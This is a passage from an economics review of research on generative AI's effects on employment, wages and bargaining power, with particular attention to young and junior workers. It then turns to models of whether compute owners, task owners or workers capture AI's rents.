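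*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all replied before OpenAI's October release.

The sample wasn't random, because colleagues passed the survey around by email and word of mouth, and it may have attracted the most worried people. The survey also measured expectations, not job losses or pay cuts. Some respondents disliked the idea of doing mathematics mainly through AI, which is a reason to leave even a secure and well-paid job. Others thought demand for mathematicians might grow, because somebody would have to keep up with AI.

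One respondent described an economic threat similar to the one in the paralegal example. A university administrator might have to choose between $2,000 of AI use for a professor and a $40,000 grant for a postdoctoral researcher. At those prices, the AI is better value if it contributes more than a twentieth of what the researcher would.

Etingof and Gerovitch expect mathematicians to become more valuable for their understanding, judgment and ability to explain. They propose that departments hire based on talks, discussion and oral examination, and stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability. Clients on Upwork similarly found it harder to judge freelancers when credentials and past ratings became less informative.

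Explaining a new proof to other mathematicians still takes expertise, so the profession won't necessarily follow the same path as inventory clerks. But the number of mathematicians no longer limits the supply of theorems, so if many young researchers leave, those who stay may not be able to charge more for proving things.

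## Employment since 2022 by age, seniority and exposure

Young mathematicians expect fewer academic jobs. In other AI-exposed occupations in the United States, employment of workers in their early twenties has already fallen, while employment of older workers has held steady or grown. AI has not visibly reduced total employment. Economists disagree about how much of the decline among young workers is due to AI.

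### How economists measure exposure

Most of this research ranks occupations by AI exposure, usually starting from O*NET, a US database of the tasks in about 800 occupations. In 2023, Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors scored each task 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of doing it, 0.5 if that would take extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks.

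Suppose a paralegal spends 50% of her time summarizing documents (scored 1), 20% filing court papers (0.5) and 30% interviewing witnesses (0). Her exposure is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.6, even if her firm bans AI.

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, adjusts such scores using records of how people use the company's Claude models. A task counts only if people use Claude for it often enough at work. It gets full weight if they hand over the whole task and half weight if Claude only assists them. If paralegals use Claude only for help with summaries, the score falls from 0.6 to 0.25. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but the adjusted measure covers only 33%. The adjusted measure reflects only one company's customers.

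Occupations can rank differently on potential exposure to AI than on current use, as the low use by clerical workers showed. Neither measure shows whether a particular employer has adopted AI.

Exposure alone doesn't explain why young workers would suffer most, since Wang and colleagues found that advertisements for senior jobs contain more AI-exposed work, on average, than those for junior jobs. Junior workers may be more vulnerable because the exposed tasks are the main reason to hire them, as Autor and Thompson argue about programmers.

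### The 19% gap

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026, revised in August) is the most influential study of young workers. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for employers of more than 26 million US workers. The main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. The study divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

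Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026. It rose by about 4% even in the most exposed group, so the records show no widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three.

If both sets of occupations had started with 100 young workers, the exposed set would now have 89 and the less exposed set 110. The gap is therefore

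1 − 89 ÷ 110 = 19%

The 19% measures how far employment in exposed occupations has fallen behind employment in other occupations, and nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the other occupations. It also counts some people twice, because a graduate who becomes a nurse instead of a programmer lowers the 89 for exposed occupations and raises the 110 for the others. Exposed occupations employed about 57% of the young workers in the sample at the start, so for every 100 young workers, exposed jobs lost about six and other jobs gained about four. Total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%.

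The gap was 15% in July 2025 and has widened since. A separate comparison, using firms in the data since 2018, shows that the gap depends sharply on age.

| Age | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed, November 2022 to June 2026 | After allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 points | −9.1 points |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
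| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Only the figures for the youngest group differ from zero with any statistical confidence, and the second of them only weakly.

This gap has opened mostly because employers have hired fewer young people. Young workers have also become less likely to leave their jobs, whereas a wave of dismissals would have increased departures. The drop in departures was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones.

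Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, which they call automation, from those where people mostly work with it, which they call complementary use. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40.

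This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason why the effect of rising interest rates on jobs would depend on how people use a chatbot. But the records describe conversations, not staffing decisions, and a senior lawyer who works through a contract with Claude may no longer need a junior.

### What national surveys add

The ADP sample over-represents large firms and AI-exposed occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether the result holds nationally by comparing the ADP data with the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell behind their employment in the least exposed by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the survey. The 2.2-point gap is small enough to be due to chance.

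The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gap is 23 points in one and 21 in the other. They disagree on education, health care and public administration, where the national survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in the most exposed occupations. Changes to the survey's population weights may explain part of the disagreement. Jobs may also have moved to employers outside the ADP sample. If, for example, office jobs in hospitals replaced some in banks, the ADP figures would exaggerate the national loss.

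Unemployment figures give even less evidence that AI has affected jobs. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Massenkoff and McCrory also found no significant difference between more and less exposed workers. McCrory got the same result with newer data in July 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*.

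These comparisons could easily miss a shortage of first jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their method can detect a difference of about one percentage point. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample. If their share of exposed jobs is similar, a 19% shortfall among them is less than 2% of the exposed workforce, and many of the missing workers will have found other jobs. A graduate who has never worked also has no previous occupation to record in the survey, so she isn't counted among the exposed unemployed.

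Massenkoff and McCrory also looked at how often people aged 22 to 25 start new jobs. Since ChatGPT's release, the monthly rate at which they enter highly exposed occupations has averaged 14% below its 2022 level, while the rate for older workers has shown no such fall. The result is barely statistically significant, and some of these young people may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to college. But it comes from a national survey and, like the payroll records, points to reduced hiring.

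### 1.5 million missing jobs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a much larger estimate from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, which they estimate is 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace.

The 1.5 million is the gap between white-collar employment and its trend, not a measured effect of AI. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 are jobs that would have been added if employment had followed the trend. The whole gap would disappear if underlying growth had slowed by about 0.7 percentage points a year after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring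 boom as possible contributors.

Like the payroll study, they conclude that the missing workers were never hired. They also find that in industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while it hardly changed in the wider economy.

### Firms that adopted AI and firms that did not

If AI is reducing junior hiring, the firms that use it most should have cut back most. Two large studies tested this and disagree.

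In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025, last revised May 2026), Hosseini and Lichtinger used online résumés of 65 million US workers at more than 280,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for somebody to build generative AI into its operations. Only 3.7% of firms had done so by March 2025, but they had about 16% of the jobs. Junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms from the start of 2023 and was about 9% lower after six quarters. Senior employment continued its earlier upward trend. Slower hiring was again the main cause of the junior decline, which was steepest in exposed occupations.

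The finding seems to conflict with experiments in which AI helped novices most. Hosseini and Lichtinger reconcile the two with a model in which a firm needs fewer juniors when each becomes more productive. In the earlier paralegal example, a newcomer summarized four bundles of documents a week without AI and 12 with it. A law firm with 48 bundles a week therefore needs 12 newcomers without AI and four with it. The other eight keep their jobs only if cheaper summaries bring in more work or if newcomers take over some of their seniors' tasks. Job advertisements from firms that adopted AI gave little sign that newcomers were taking over senior tasks. AI-exposed tasks became rarer in junior advertisements, but senior tasks did not move into them.

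Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, studied 11 exposed occupations in Denmark, including software developers, office clerks and journalists. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to official employment records. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark as well. But workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots had not cut early-career jobs more than others. Among workers who used chatbots, the estimates rule out an average change of more than 2% in hours worked.

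The two studies define adoption differently. A Danish employer could count as an adopter just by encouraging staff to use chatbots, whereas the American adopters were recruiting people to reorganize work around AI. That could explain a larger effect in the United States. But firms that recruit AI specialists are unusually large, and could have been cutting junior hiring for other reasons. Hosseini and Lichtinger compare juniors with seniors inside the same firm and allow for industry-wide changes, which reduces this risk but can't remove it.

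The timing is also odd, because junior employment at the American adopters began to fall within months of ChatGPT's release, when the technology could do little of a junior's job unaided. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for roles they expected AI to take over soon. If non-adopters did the same, comparing them with adopters would understate the effect. This might help explain the Danish result, but nobody has tested it directly.

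Other evidence on firms that adopt AI is more positive. SIEPR cites a study in which firms that bought business AI services increased employment by 10% over the next two years, although growing firms probably buy more of everything, including AI services. In Census Bureau data, only 5% of firms report any effect of AI on employment, and as many report gains as losses.

The Danish study is the better guide to the effects of ordinary chatbot use up to the end of 2024, because it measures use directly. The American study is more informative about firms that redesign jobs around AI, a change closer to what the barbell account predicts. Both studies end before AI agents could complete much professional work without help.

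### Interest rates, remote work and education

A study by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, described in a Brookings review of research on AI and jobs, shows that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall faster than others in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They think interest rates fit the timing better than AI does. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before the release.

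In a reply published in February, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) pointed out that AI-exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates, while construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. In the August revision, allowing for this sensitivity narrows the gap for the youngest workers only from 17.9 points to 17.8. The sensitivity measure relies on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect on software companies that lost cheap funding. However, the gap remains after excluding technology firms and computing occupations.

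They also concede that when they compare young workers with others in the same firm, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, so other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they acknowledge that improvements to their data have since made these within-firm estimates more sensitive to the choice of method.

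Remote work is a second possible explanation. New staff may learn more slowly away from colleagues, which would make them less worth hiring, and many AI-exposed jobs are easy to do from home. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. But in the ADP data, accounting for remote work reduces the gap only from 17.9 to 15.2 points, and the gap also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job postings instead of payrolls, but nobody has yet fully explained the disagreement.

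Education is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap, as the table shows. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so employers may have found recent graduates less prepared. But colleges teach much of the written, standardized knowledge that language models reproduce well, so this adjustment could also remove part of AI's effect. Exposed occupations with few graduates have lost young workers too, which poor college preparation can't easily explain.

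Exposed occupations had also done unusually well early in the pandemic, so some decline was likely. Young workers' relative employment in these occupations rose about 13 points to a peak in mid-2020 and returned to its 2018–19 level by November 2022. It has since dropped about 17 points below that level, and kept falling after interest rates peaked.

Most plausibly, the decline began for several reasons and AI added to it from about 2024. The continued widening and the link with automation make a purely cyclical explanation unlikely. The size of AI's contribution is still unknown, and the 19% figure is a poor estimate of it.

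### A missing first rung

The employment data mainly show losses at the start of careers, whereas the barbell account predicts them in the middle. From their early thirties upwards, workers in exposed occupations have done about as well as others their age. There is no sign yet of losses among mid-career workers, such as a paralegal with eight years' experience.

The exposed jobs also mostly pay above the middle of the wage range. Massenkoff and McCrory found that, just before ChatGPT's release, workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce earned 47% more on average than those with no measured exposure. Data-entry and customer-service jobs are among the exceptions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in exposed occupations with few graduates, employment had also fallen behind for workers up to the age of 30. Of their findings, this most resembles the earlier loss of clerical work.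 But they rank occupations by exposure, not pay, so they don't directly test whether the middle of the wage range is shrinking.

Hosseini and Lichtinger report one result that resembles a hollow middle. Among juniors at adopting firms, graduates of mid-ranking universities had the largest relative losses, while graduates of the most and least prestigious universities lost less. If prestige is a rough guide to how employers judge ability, firms may be keeping the candidates they rate highest and the cheapest ones. The result comes from a supplementary analysis and covers only juniors, so it needs to be replicated before it can support a general claim about average workers.

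These findings do not settle the barbell's second premise, because experienced workers can keep their jobs and still lose scarcity rent. So far, base pay in the ADP data has changed far less than employment.

A fall in entry-level hiring could still reduce the number of mid-career workers years later. Suppose a profession takes on 100 trainees a year, half of whom are still there eight years later and then work for another 20 years. It has 1,000 experienced members. If it takes on only 80 trainees a year from 2023, the experienced group stays the same size until 2031. After that, 40 people join it each year while 50 leave, so it shrinks by ten a year. By 2036 it would still have about 950 members, but its youngest cohorts would be a fifth smaller than before.

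Whether employers will need those people depends on what AI can do by then. If it still can't do experienced workers' jobs, those workers will become scarcer and their pay should rise, which is the reverse of the barbell prediction. If it can, employers will need fewer of them, and today's junior job losses will have been an early stage of the trough. Employers have to decide whether to train people before they know which will happen.

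A firm also has a reason to train too few juniors. Juniors used to repay part of the cost of their training by doing routine work, and AI now does some of that work more cheaply. The firm can save money by hiring no trainees and recruiting experienced staff from competitors later, but this fails if its competitors have also stopped hiring trainees.

Hosseini and Lichtinger note that junior hiring could recover if firms have overestimated how soon AI will take over entry-level work. A recovery would help new graduates more than those who missed a first job between 2023 and 2026, who would be competing for the same openings several years after leaving university. Early-career earnings strongly influence later earnings, so even a temporary fall in hiring could have a lasting effect on their pay.

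## Wages and bargaining power since 2022

Pay data test the barbell account's second premise more directly than employment data do, because workers can lose scarcity rent without losing their jobs. Employers seldom cut existing employees' wages, so any fall should appear first in pay offers to new hires and may take years to show in average pay.

Most estimates since 2022, like the 19% employment gap, also compare exposed jobs with less exposed ones, so they can show exposed jobs falling behind on pay even if nobody in them takes a cut.

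### Lower pay in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence of wage losses comes from *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026). The paper covers US industries that depend heavily on office work, such as finance, information and professional services. It uses median hourly wages in 431 occupations from 2018 to 2025, taken from an official survey of employers. It also uses advertised wages and an estimated starting wage for each new position up to June 2026, both from Revelio Labs, which compiles data from online professional profiles.

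The analysis of official data compares more and less exposed occupations within the same industry and year, so a bad year for banks can't explain the results. The analysis of Revelio data compares them within the same firm and year, which also rules out a bad year at one particular bank, and it allows for changes in each local labour market. Both analyses allow for how easily people could do each job from home.

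By 2025, the median wage in an occupation at the 90th percentile of AI exposure had fallen 4.9% relative to the median wage in one at the 10th. By the same comparison, advertised wages had fallen 8.7% and starting wages 10.8% by 2026. The official data showed no detectable change in employment.

Starting wages fell most in the information industry, and the effect was more than twice as large at firms with over 250 employees as at firms with fewer than 50. Allowing for new workers' education, experience, sex and race hardly changed the estimate.

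Workers who listed generative AI skills on their profiles had starting pay 8% to 9% higher than comparable colleagues. But starting pay fell in groups of jobs where these skills became more common. This fits McGurk and Khachaturov's argument about scarcity, since a paralegal who learns to use AI stands out only until her colleagues learn too. However, people choose which skills to list, so the comparison can't establish cause.

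The size of the fall in median wages is much less certain than its direction. Azar and colleagues weighted their data to make more and less exposed occupations comparable. Without that adjustment, the average fall since 2023 is roughly 1.3% rather than 4.6%. The gap in the official series also narrowed in 2025, from 6.7% in 2024, while the gap in starting wages kept growing.

Staff turnover also suggests a fall in pay smaller than 4.9%. Before ChatGPT, about 16% of workers in the Revelio data left their employer each year. At that rate, about two-fifths of a firm's staff would be new after three years. If all the new staff had started on 5% less, average pay would have fallen by only 2%. For it to fall by 4.9%, employers would also have had to hold back the pay of existing staff.

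### Fewer moves between employers

An employer has to pay people enough to keep them. Suppose a law firm pays a paralegal $60,000 and a rival would pay her $58,000. If AI leads the rival to lower its offer to $50,000, her firm can give her smaller raises for years without losing her, even if she is as useful as ever.

People in jobs exposed to AI have become less likely to change jobs. Azar and colleagues found that the share who went straight to another job each year fell by 2.8 percentage points more at the 90th percentile of exposure than at the 10th, a difference of more than a quarter of the earlier share. The share who left and stayed out of work did not clearly change. Departures fell at every level of seniority and in every age group, so the loss of mobility is more widespread than the loss of pay.

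They also estimated how strongly pay affects people's decisions to leave. In the most exposed fifth of the sample, 1% higher pay used to reduce departures by about 5.2%. Since ChatGPT's release, it has reduced them by about 2.9%. A standard formula converts this responsiveness into a measure of employer power:

(value of what a worker produces − pay) ÷ pay = 1 ÷ (2 × responsiveness)

For the most exposed fifth, the result rises from about 10% to 17%, so a worker whose output stayed the same would earn about 6% less.

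Azar and colleagues offer the calculation only as an illustration. For the least exposed fifth, the result rises from about 27% to 37%, which would reduce pay by about 7%. If the formula is right, employers' growing power lowered pay at least as much in the less exposed jobs as in the more exposed ones, so it doesn't explain why exposed jobs fell behind.

Weaker demand for exposed work is a simpler explanation, because it would reduce both pay and the number of outside offers. The study can't separate weaker demand from other causes, such as choosier employers. Fear may also contribute. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* suggests that executives' talk of replacing workers could discourage people from asking for raises or risking a new job.

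### Studies that find little change

Davis compared wage growth since late 2022 across 205 US occupations and found no relationship with AI exposure (*AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, February 2026). Average weekly pay in computer systems design rose 16.7%, against 7.5% nationally, even though the industry's employment fell by 5%.

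Average pay can rise simply because firms employ fewer beginners, as it did in the earlier example when the lower-paid translators left. The decline in junior hiring could therefore hide some lost pay in Davis's averages.

The ADP payroll records allow a better test because they separate new hires from people who stayed with the same employer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay for those who stayed grew slightly more slowly in AI-exposed jobs. Starting pay had no clear link with exposure for young recruits, and it rose modestly faster in exposed jobs for older recruits. These starting-pay results conflict with the 10.8% fall in starting wages.

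The two studies may disagree partly because of what they cover. The ADP payroll study includes all industries, while Azar and colleagues chose industries where they expected early effects. Base pay also leaves out bonuses, commission and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Firm size makes the disagreement harder to explain, because ADP's sample contains many large firms, and Azar and colleagues found the biggest losses at large firms.

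Changes in who gets hired could account for more of it. Revelio estimates starting pay partly from the employer, job title, location and seniority, so it comes closer to measuring the going rate for a kind of job. Payroll records show what the people hired earn. Suppose a law firm used to hire two outstanding trainees at $60,000 each and eight ordinary ones at $50,000 each, for an average of $52,000. It now hires only two outstanding trainees, at $55,000 each. Average pay has risen by $3,000, although outstanding trainees earn $5,000 less than before. Neither study measures ability well enough to show whether this happened.

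*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimates that earnings fell by about 2.7% for new hires who settled into a job. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 6% to a rise of less than 1%, so there may have been no loss.

In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who did not, and ruled out an average effect on earnings of more than 2% by the end of 2024. They found no significant effect even among daily users or in occupations with flexible pay. Most of the workers negotiated pay with their employers every year, so rigid contracts probably don't explain the lack of effect.

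This is good evidence that using a chatbot had not yet changed a person's own pay, but it is a weak test of whether AI lowers pay by making skills less scarce, because that can affect users and non-users alike. The magazine illustrator's fee fell by $140 although she didn't use AI, and an illustrator who did use it would face the same competition. If both lost the same amount, comparing them would show no effect.

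### Schooling and experience

Davis did find a pattern once he accounted for each occupation's experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers out-earn beginners. The median premium was 40%. The premium was below 10% for fast-food cooks and ticket agents, and above 100% for lawyers and credit analysts.

In occupations with no experience premium, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure was associated with wage growth 0.28 percentage points lower. At the median premium, the difference was 0.05 points and could easily be due to chance. At the 90th percentile of the premium, the same increase was associated with wage growth about 0.2 points higher.

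Davis explains this by distinguishing codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks, from tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice. AI readily supplies codified knowledge and may make tacit knowledge more useful. He concludes that returns to experience are rising in exposed occupations, but his data show only that exposed occupations that already rewarded experience did better than those that did not.

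*Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) uses earnings from a US government household survey up to June 2026 to compare the return to schooling in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the return in the least exposed quarter. Before ChatGPT, an extra year of schooling raised pay in the most exposed occupations by about 7.5%. Since then, that return has fallen by about 0.55 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations.

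In one model, workers and AI both supply codified knowledge. If a worker has ten units of it and another year at college would add one, that year increases the knowledge available for her job by 10%. If AI supplies another ten units to everyone, the same year adds only 5%. Her education still helps, but it gives her less of an advantage over people with less schooling.

The return to another year of experience rose by 0.26 percentage points for people three years into their careers, did not clearly change at 15 years, and fell by 0.12 points at 25. Levy Yeyati and colleagues attribute the early-career rise to judgement gained through practice, and the late-career fall to skills that belong to older ways of working.

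These figures give the value of one more year of experience, so comparing people at different career stages requires adding up the yearly values. On the study's fitted curve, somebody with 18 years' experience has gained almost 3% relative to a beginner in the same occupation, and somebody with 25 years has gained about 2.4%. The advantage disappears at about 36 years. People in mid-career have done better than those at either end, which is the opposite of a hollow middle. More flexible curves also show the value of experience rising early in a career and falling late, though the turning point depends on the curve.

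### Low earners in America and graduates in Beijing

Experience and pay are different measures, so losses could still be concentrated in the middle of the wage range. To look for this, Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, divided occupations into four groups by pay in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They measured exposure to AI by how people actually use Anthropic's models, and used official wage data up to 2025.

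| Occupations by pay before 2023 | Estimated change in real wages linked to exposure | Statistical strength |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-paid quarter | −10.7% | Strong |
| Second quarter | −5.7% | Not significant |
| Third quarter | −4.0% | Weak |
| Highest-paid quarter | −2.8% | Not significant |

Overall, wages in the most exposed occupations fell 6.7% behind those in less exposed ones. The losses shrink as pay rises, with no sign that the middle did worst. But Axios reports that only 11 occupations counted as highly exposed, so each quarter of the table contains very few. Demand for electricians and construction workers to build data centres may also have raised pay in the less exposed group.

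Edlich and Slok suggest that firms are keeping AI's productivity gains by holding down wages. They can't test this because their data cover wages and employment but not productivity or profits.

The pattern in Beijing was the reverse. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, matched five million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 to the city's neighbourhoods. After ChatGPT's release, advertised pay in neighbourhoods one standard deviation more exposed to generative AI fell by 13% to 14% relative to others. The fall was about 17.5% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024, when it was no longer statistically significant.

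He and colleagues found that the wage gap between neighbourhoods highly exposed to AI and the rest of the city narrowed, although they call their findings "polarization". The exposed neighbourhoods paid more and employed more graduates, so their losses reduced the gap. The researchers' explanation is that AI lets less educated people do work that used to need a degree, while graduates keep crowding into the same districts.

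The timing weakens the link with AI, because advertised pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021, the year China's government tightened its regulation of technology companies. The study controls for each neighbourhood's dependence on the technology industry, which reduces this problem. The evidence for the study's explanation is weaker, because its most direct tests of the effects of education and crowding are not statistically significant. Another set of regressions, taken literally, implies that a one-standard-deviation rise in education multiplies a neighbourhood's pay by more than five, which suggests an error in the units.

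The narrowing gap in Beijing is compatible with losses among junior workers in the US. A new graduate in an office job is highly educated for her age but has little work experience. If AI reduces the value of what she learned at college, she can lose ground both to less educated workers and to experienced colleagues. The fall in the US return to schooling and the early rise in the return to experience fit this explanation.

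### A slope or a barbell

The clearest test of how mid-career workers have fared comes from splitting starting wages by seniority. Azar and colleagues did this twice and got different results. The earlier version, *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025), compares exposed firms with unexposed ones. The 2026 version compares occupations within the same firm, which removes the effects of anything that happened to the firm as a whole.

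| Level of new position | 2025 version | 2026 version, average since 2023 | 2026 version, 2026 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | −6.3% | −4.2% | −7.5% |
| Mid-level | −5.9% | −2.5% | −3.2% |
| Senior | Stable or higher | −1.8%, not significant | −1.8%, not significant |

In the 2025 version, mid-level workers lost almost as much as juniors, and seniors lost nothing. This still isn't a barbell pattern, because juniors did no better than mid-level workers. In the 2026 version, losses shrink more clearly with seniority, but the mid-level and senior estimates are close enough that the true difference between them could be small.

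Rank matters more than youth here. Juniors lost pay in every age group, and the largest estimated loss was among those over 40. These older juniors' skills might be suited to earlier ways of working, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest, or they might find it harder to change occupation.

The slope doesn't fit one version of the scarcity argument well. In the earlier example, AI lowered the most a law firm would pay an experienced paralegal but left newcomers' pay unchanged. By that reasoning, experienced workers should lose most, but in the wage data beginners did. Existing contracts can't easily explain this, because the seniority estimates concern starting pay in new positions. The results better fit Autor and Thompson's account of programmers, in which AI takes over juniors' expert tasks and seniors' inexpert ones.

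Mid-level workers have probably still lost some of their scarcity rent. In the 2025 version, exposed firms created relatively more mid-level positions, but paid less for them and expected less education. Azar and colleagues suggest this may have happened because displaced juniors were seeking mid-level work and firms were promoting people sooner. If so, AI can lower mid-level pay by automating the jobs below, before it can do mid-level work itself.

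AI may also reach mid-level tasks directly. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates occupations by how well their tasks suit reinforcement learning, a method that trains AI by trial and error on work whose results a computer can score. On a seniority scale from 1 for entry-level jobs to 7 for executives, the ratings are highest between about 3 and 3.6. They measure what AI could learn and don't predict what employers will pay, but they offer one reason why losses that are now greatest among junior workers could later become greatest in the middle.

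## Who captures the profit from AI production

When AI lowers what an employer pays for work, the employer may keep the savings, customers may receive them through lower prices, or the companies that supply the AI may collect them in fees. The barbell account's third premise is that the suppliers keep much of the savings. McGurk and Khachaturov rely mainly on research about digital platforms, but company accounts available by late 2026 allow a more direct test.

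### Revenue, profit and rent

The AI developer in an earlier example spent $1 billion training a model and 5 cents generating each picture. Suppose it sells 10 billion pictures at 20 cents each, earning $2 billion in revenue. Its costs total $1.5 billion, so its accounting profit is $500 million. If its investors could have earned $100 million from an equally risky investment, the other $400 million is rent, which exists only because nobody else sells a similar model.

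Now suppose a rival trains a model that is just as good, and competition pushes the price down to 6 cents. Even if the first developer keeps every customer, it takes in only $600 million and loses $900 million, while its customers save $1.4 billion on the same pictures.

High training costs can also protect the first developer, because a rival that foresees a price war may decide not to train a competing model. The outcome depends on how many companies can afford to train a competitive model and are willing to risk the money. The developer's share price could be high in either case, since it reflects the profits investors expect in later years.

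### When compute is scarce and when it isn't

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models an economy in which people and AI agents solve problems. A person's knowledge, between 0 and 1, is the share of problems she can solve alone. If she gets stuck, she can ask a more knowledgeable colleague, who has to give up time to help. All AI agents have the same knowledge, and each needs one unit of compute, the processing power that runs a trained model.

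In Ide and Talamàs's model, firms bid for compute until its price equals what an AI agent earns by working alone. If solving a problem is worth 1 and AI solves 85% of problems, a unit of compute rents for 0.85. The company that trained the AI earns nothing, because Ide and Talamàs assume that every firm can use the AI and pays only for compute.

Their formulas also determine wages. The table below is for an economy where people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each request for help takes half the helper's time.

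| Problems a person can solve alone | Pay before AI | Pay with AI that solves 85% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 85% | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| All | 1.58 | 2.00 |

The least knowledgeable workers gain because AI gives them cheap help. The most knowledgeable gain because AI does the routine work and leaves them only the hard problems. Workers at AI's own level lose because a firm can now rent an AI that matches them for 0.85. As in the barbell, the losers are between two groups of winners, but here both winning groups are workers, and the losers are near the top of the knowledge range. A much weaker AI also harms the least knowledgeable, because it competes with them for routine work while the best experts switch to supervising AI.

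Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, builds on this model to examine what happens if compute outgrows the supply of tasks. A task's owner is whoever has work to give out and collects the payment for it, such as a magazine with pages to illustrate. Garicano finds three regimes.

| Regime | Who is paid |
|---|---|
| More tasks than compute can handle | Compute owners collect everything an AI earns working alone. People at every level keep their jobs, because their work saves compute. |
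| More compute than tasks, and AI can work alone | Task owners collect what AI earns. Compute earns nothing. People who know less than AI lose their jobs, and those who know more handle what it can't solve. |
| More compute than tasks, but every task needs a person | Workers collect all the income, and differences in pay shrink. Neither compute nor tasks earn a rent. |

Ide and Talamàs call compute abundant in their main case, meaning that there is more of it than people have time to work with. Garicano calls it scarce in the same case because there are still more tasks than compute to do them.

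Only the first regime produces the barbell's left peak as McGurk and Khachaturov describe it. In the second, the rent may go to a company that owns no AI. Garicano's example of the third is radiology, where demand and wages are at record levels although AI beat radiologists on some benchmarks as early as 2017. He attributes this to legal liability and the unpredictability of real cases, which keep a person involved in each case. The example supports his claim that income goes to workers, but it's weaker evidence about pay differences, because limits on who may practise also keep radiologists scarce.

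### The price of a new task

The number of tasks isn't fixed, because somebody can turn a vague need into a job that AI can attempt. This means specifying the work, supplying the right data, checking the result and making it safe to pay for. Garicano calls the expense the packaging cost. Competition then sets two prices:

price of a task = packaging cost or AI's success rate, whichever is lower

price of compute = AI's success rate − price of a task

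Suppose AI succeeds 80% of the time and packaging a task costs 0.3. Entrepreneurs keep creating tasks until compute is scarce again, at which point a task's owner gets 0.3 and compute earns 0.5. The 0.3 only covers the packaging cost for an entrepreneur who has just created the task, but it is all profit for an owner whose task already existed and cost nothing to package.

If packaging costs 0.9, nobody will pay that for something worth 0.8, so no new tasks appear. If there is already more compute than work for it, some compute lies idle and the price of compute falls to zero. Owners of existing tasks then take the full 0.8, which is rent because no newcomer can profitably compete with them.

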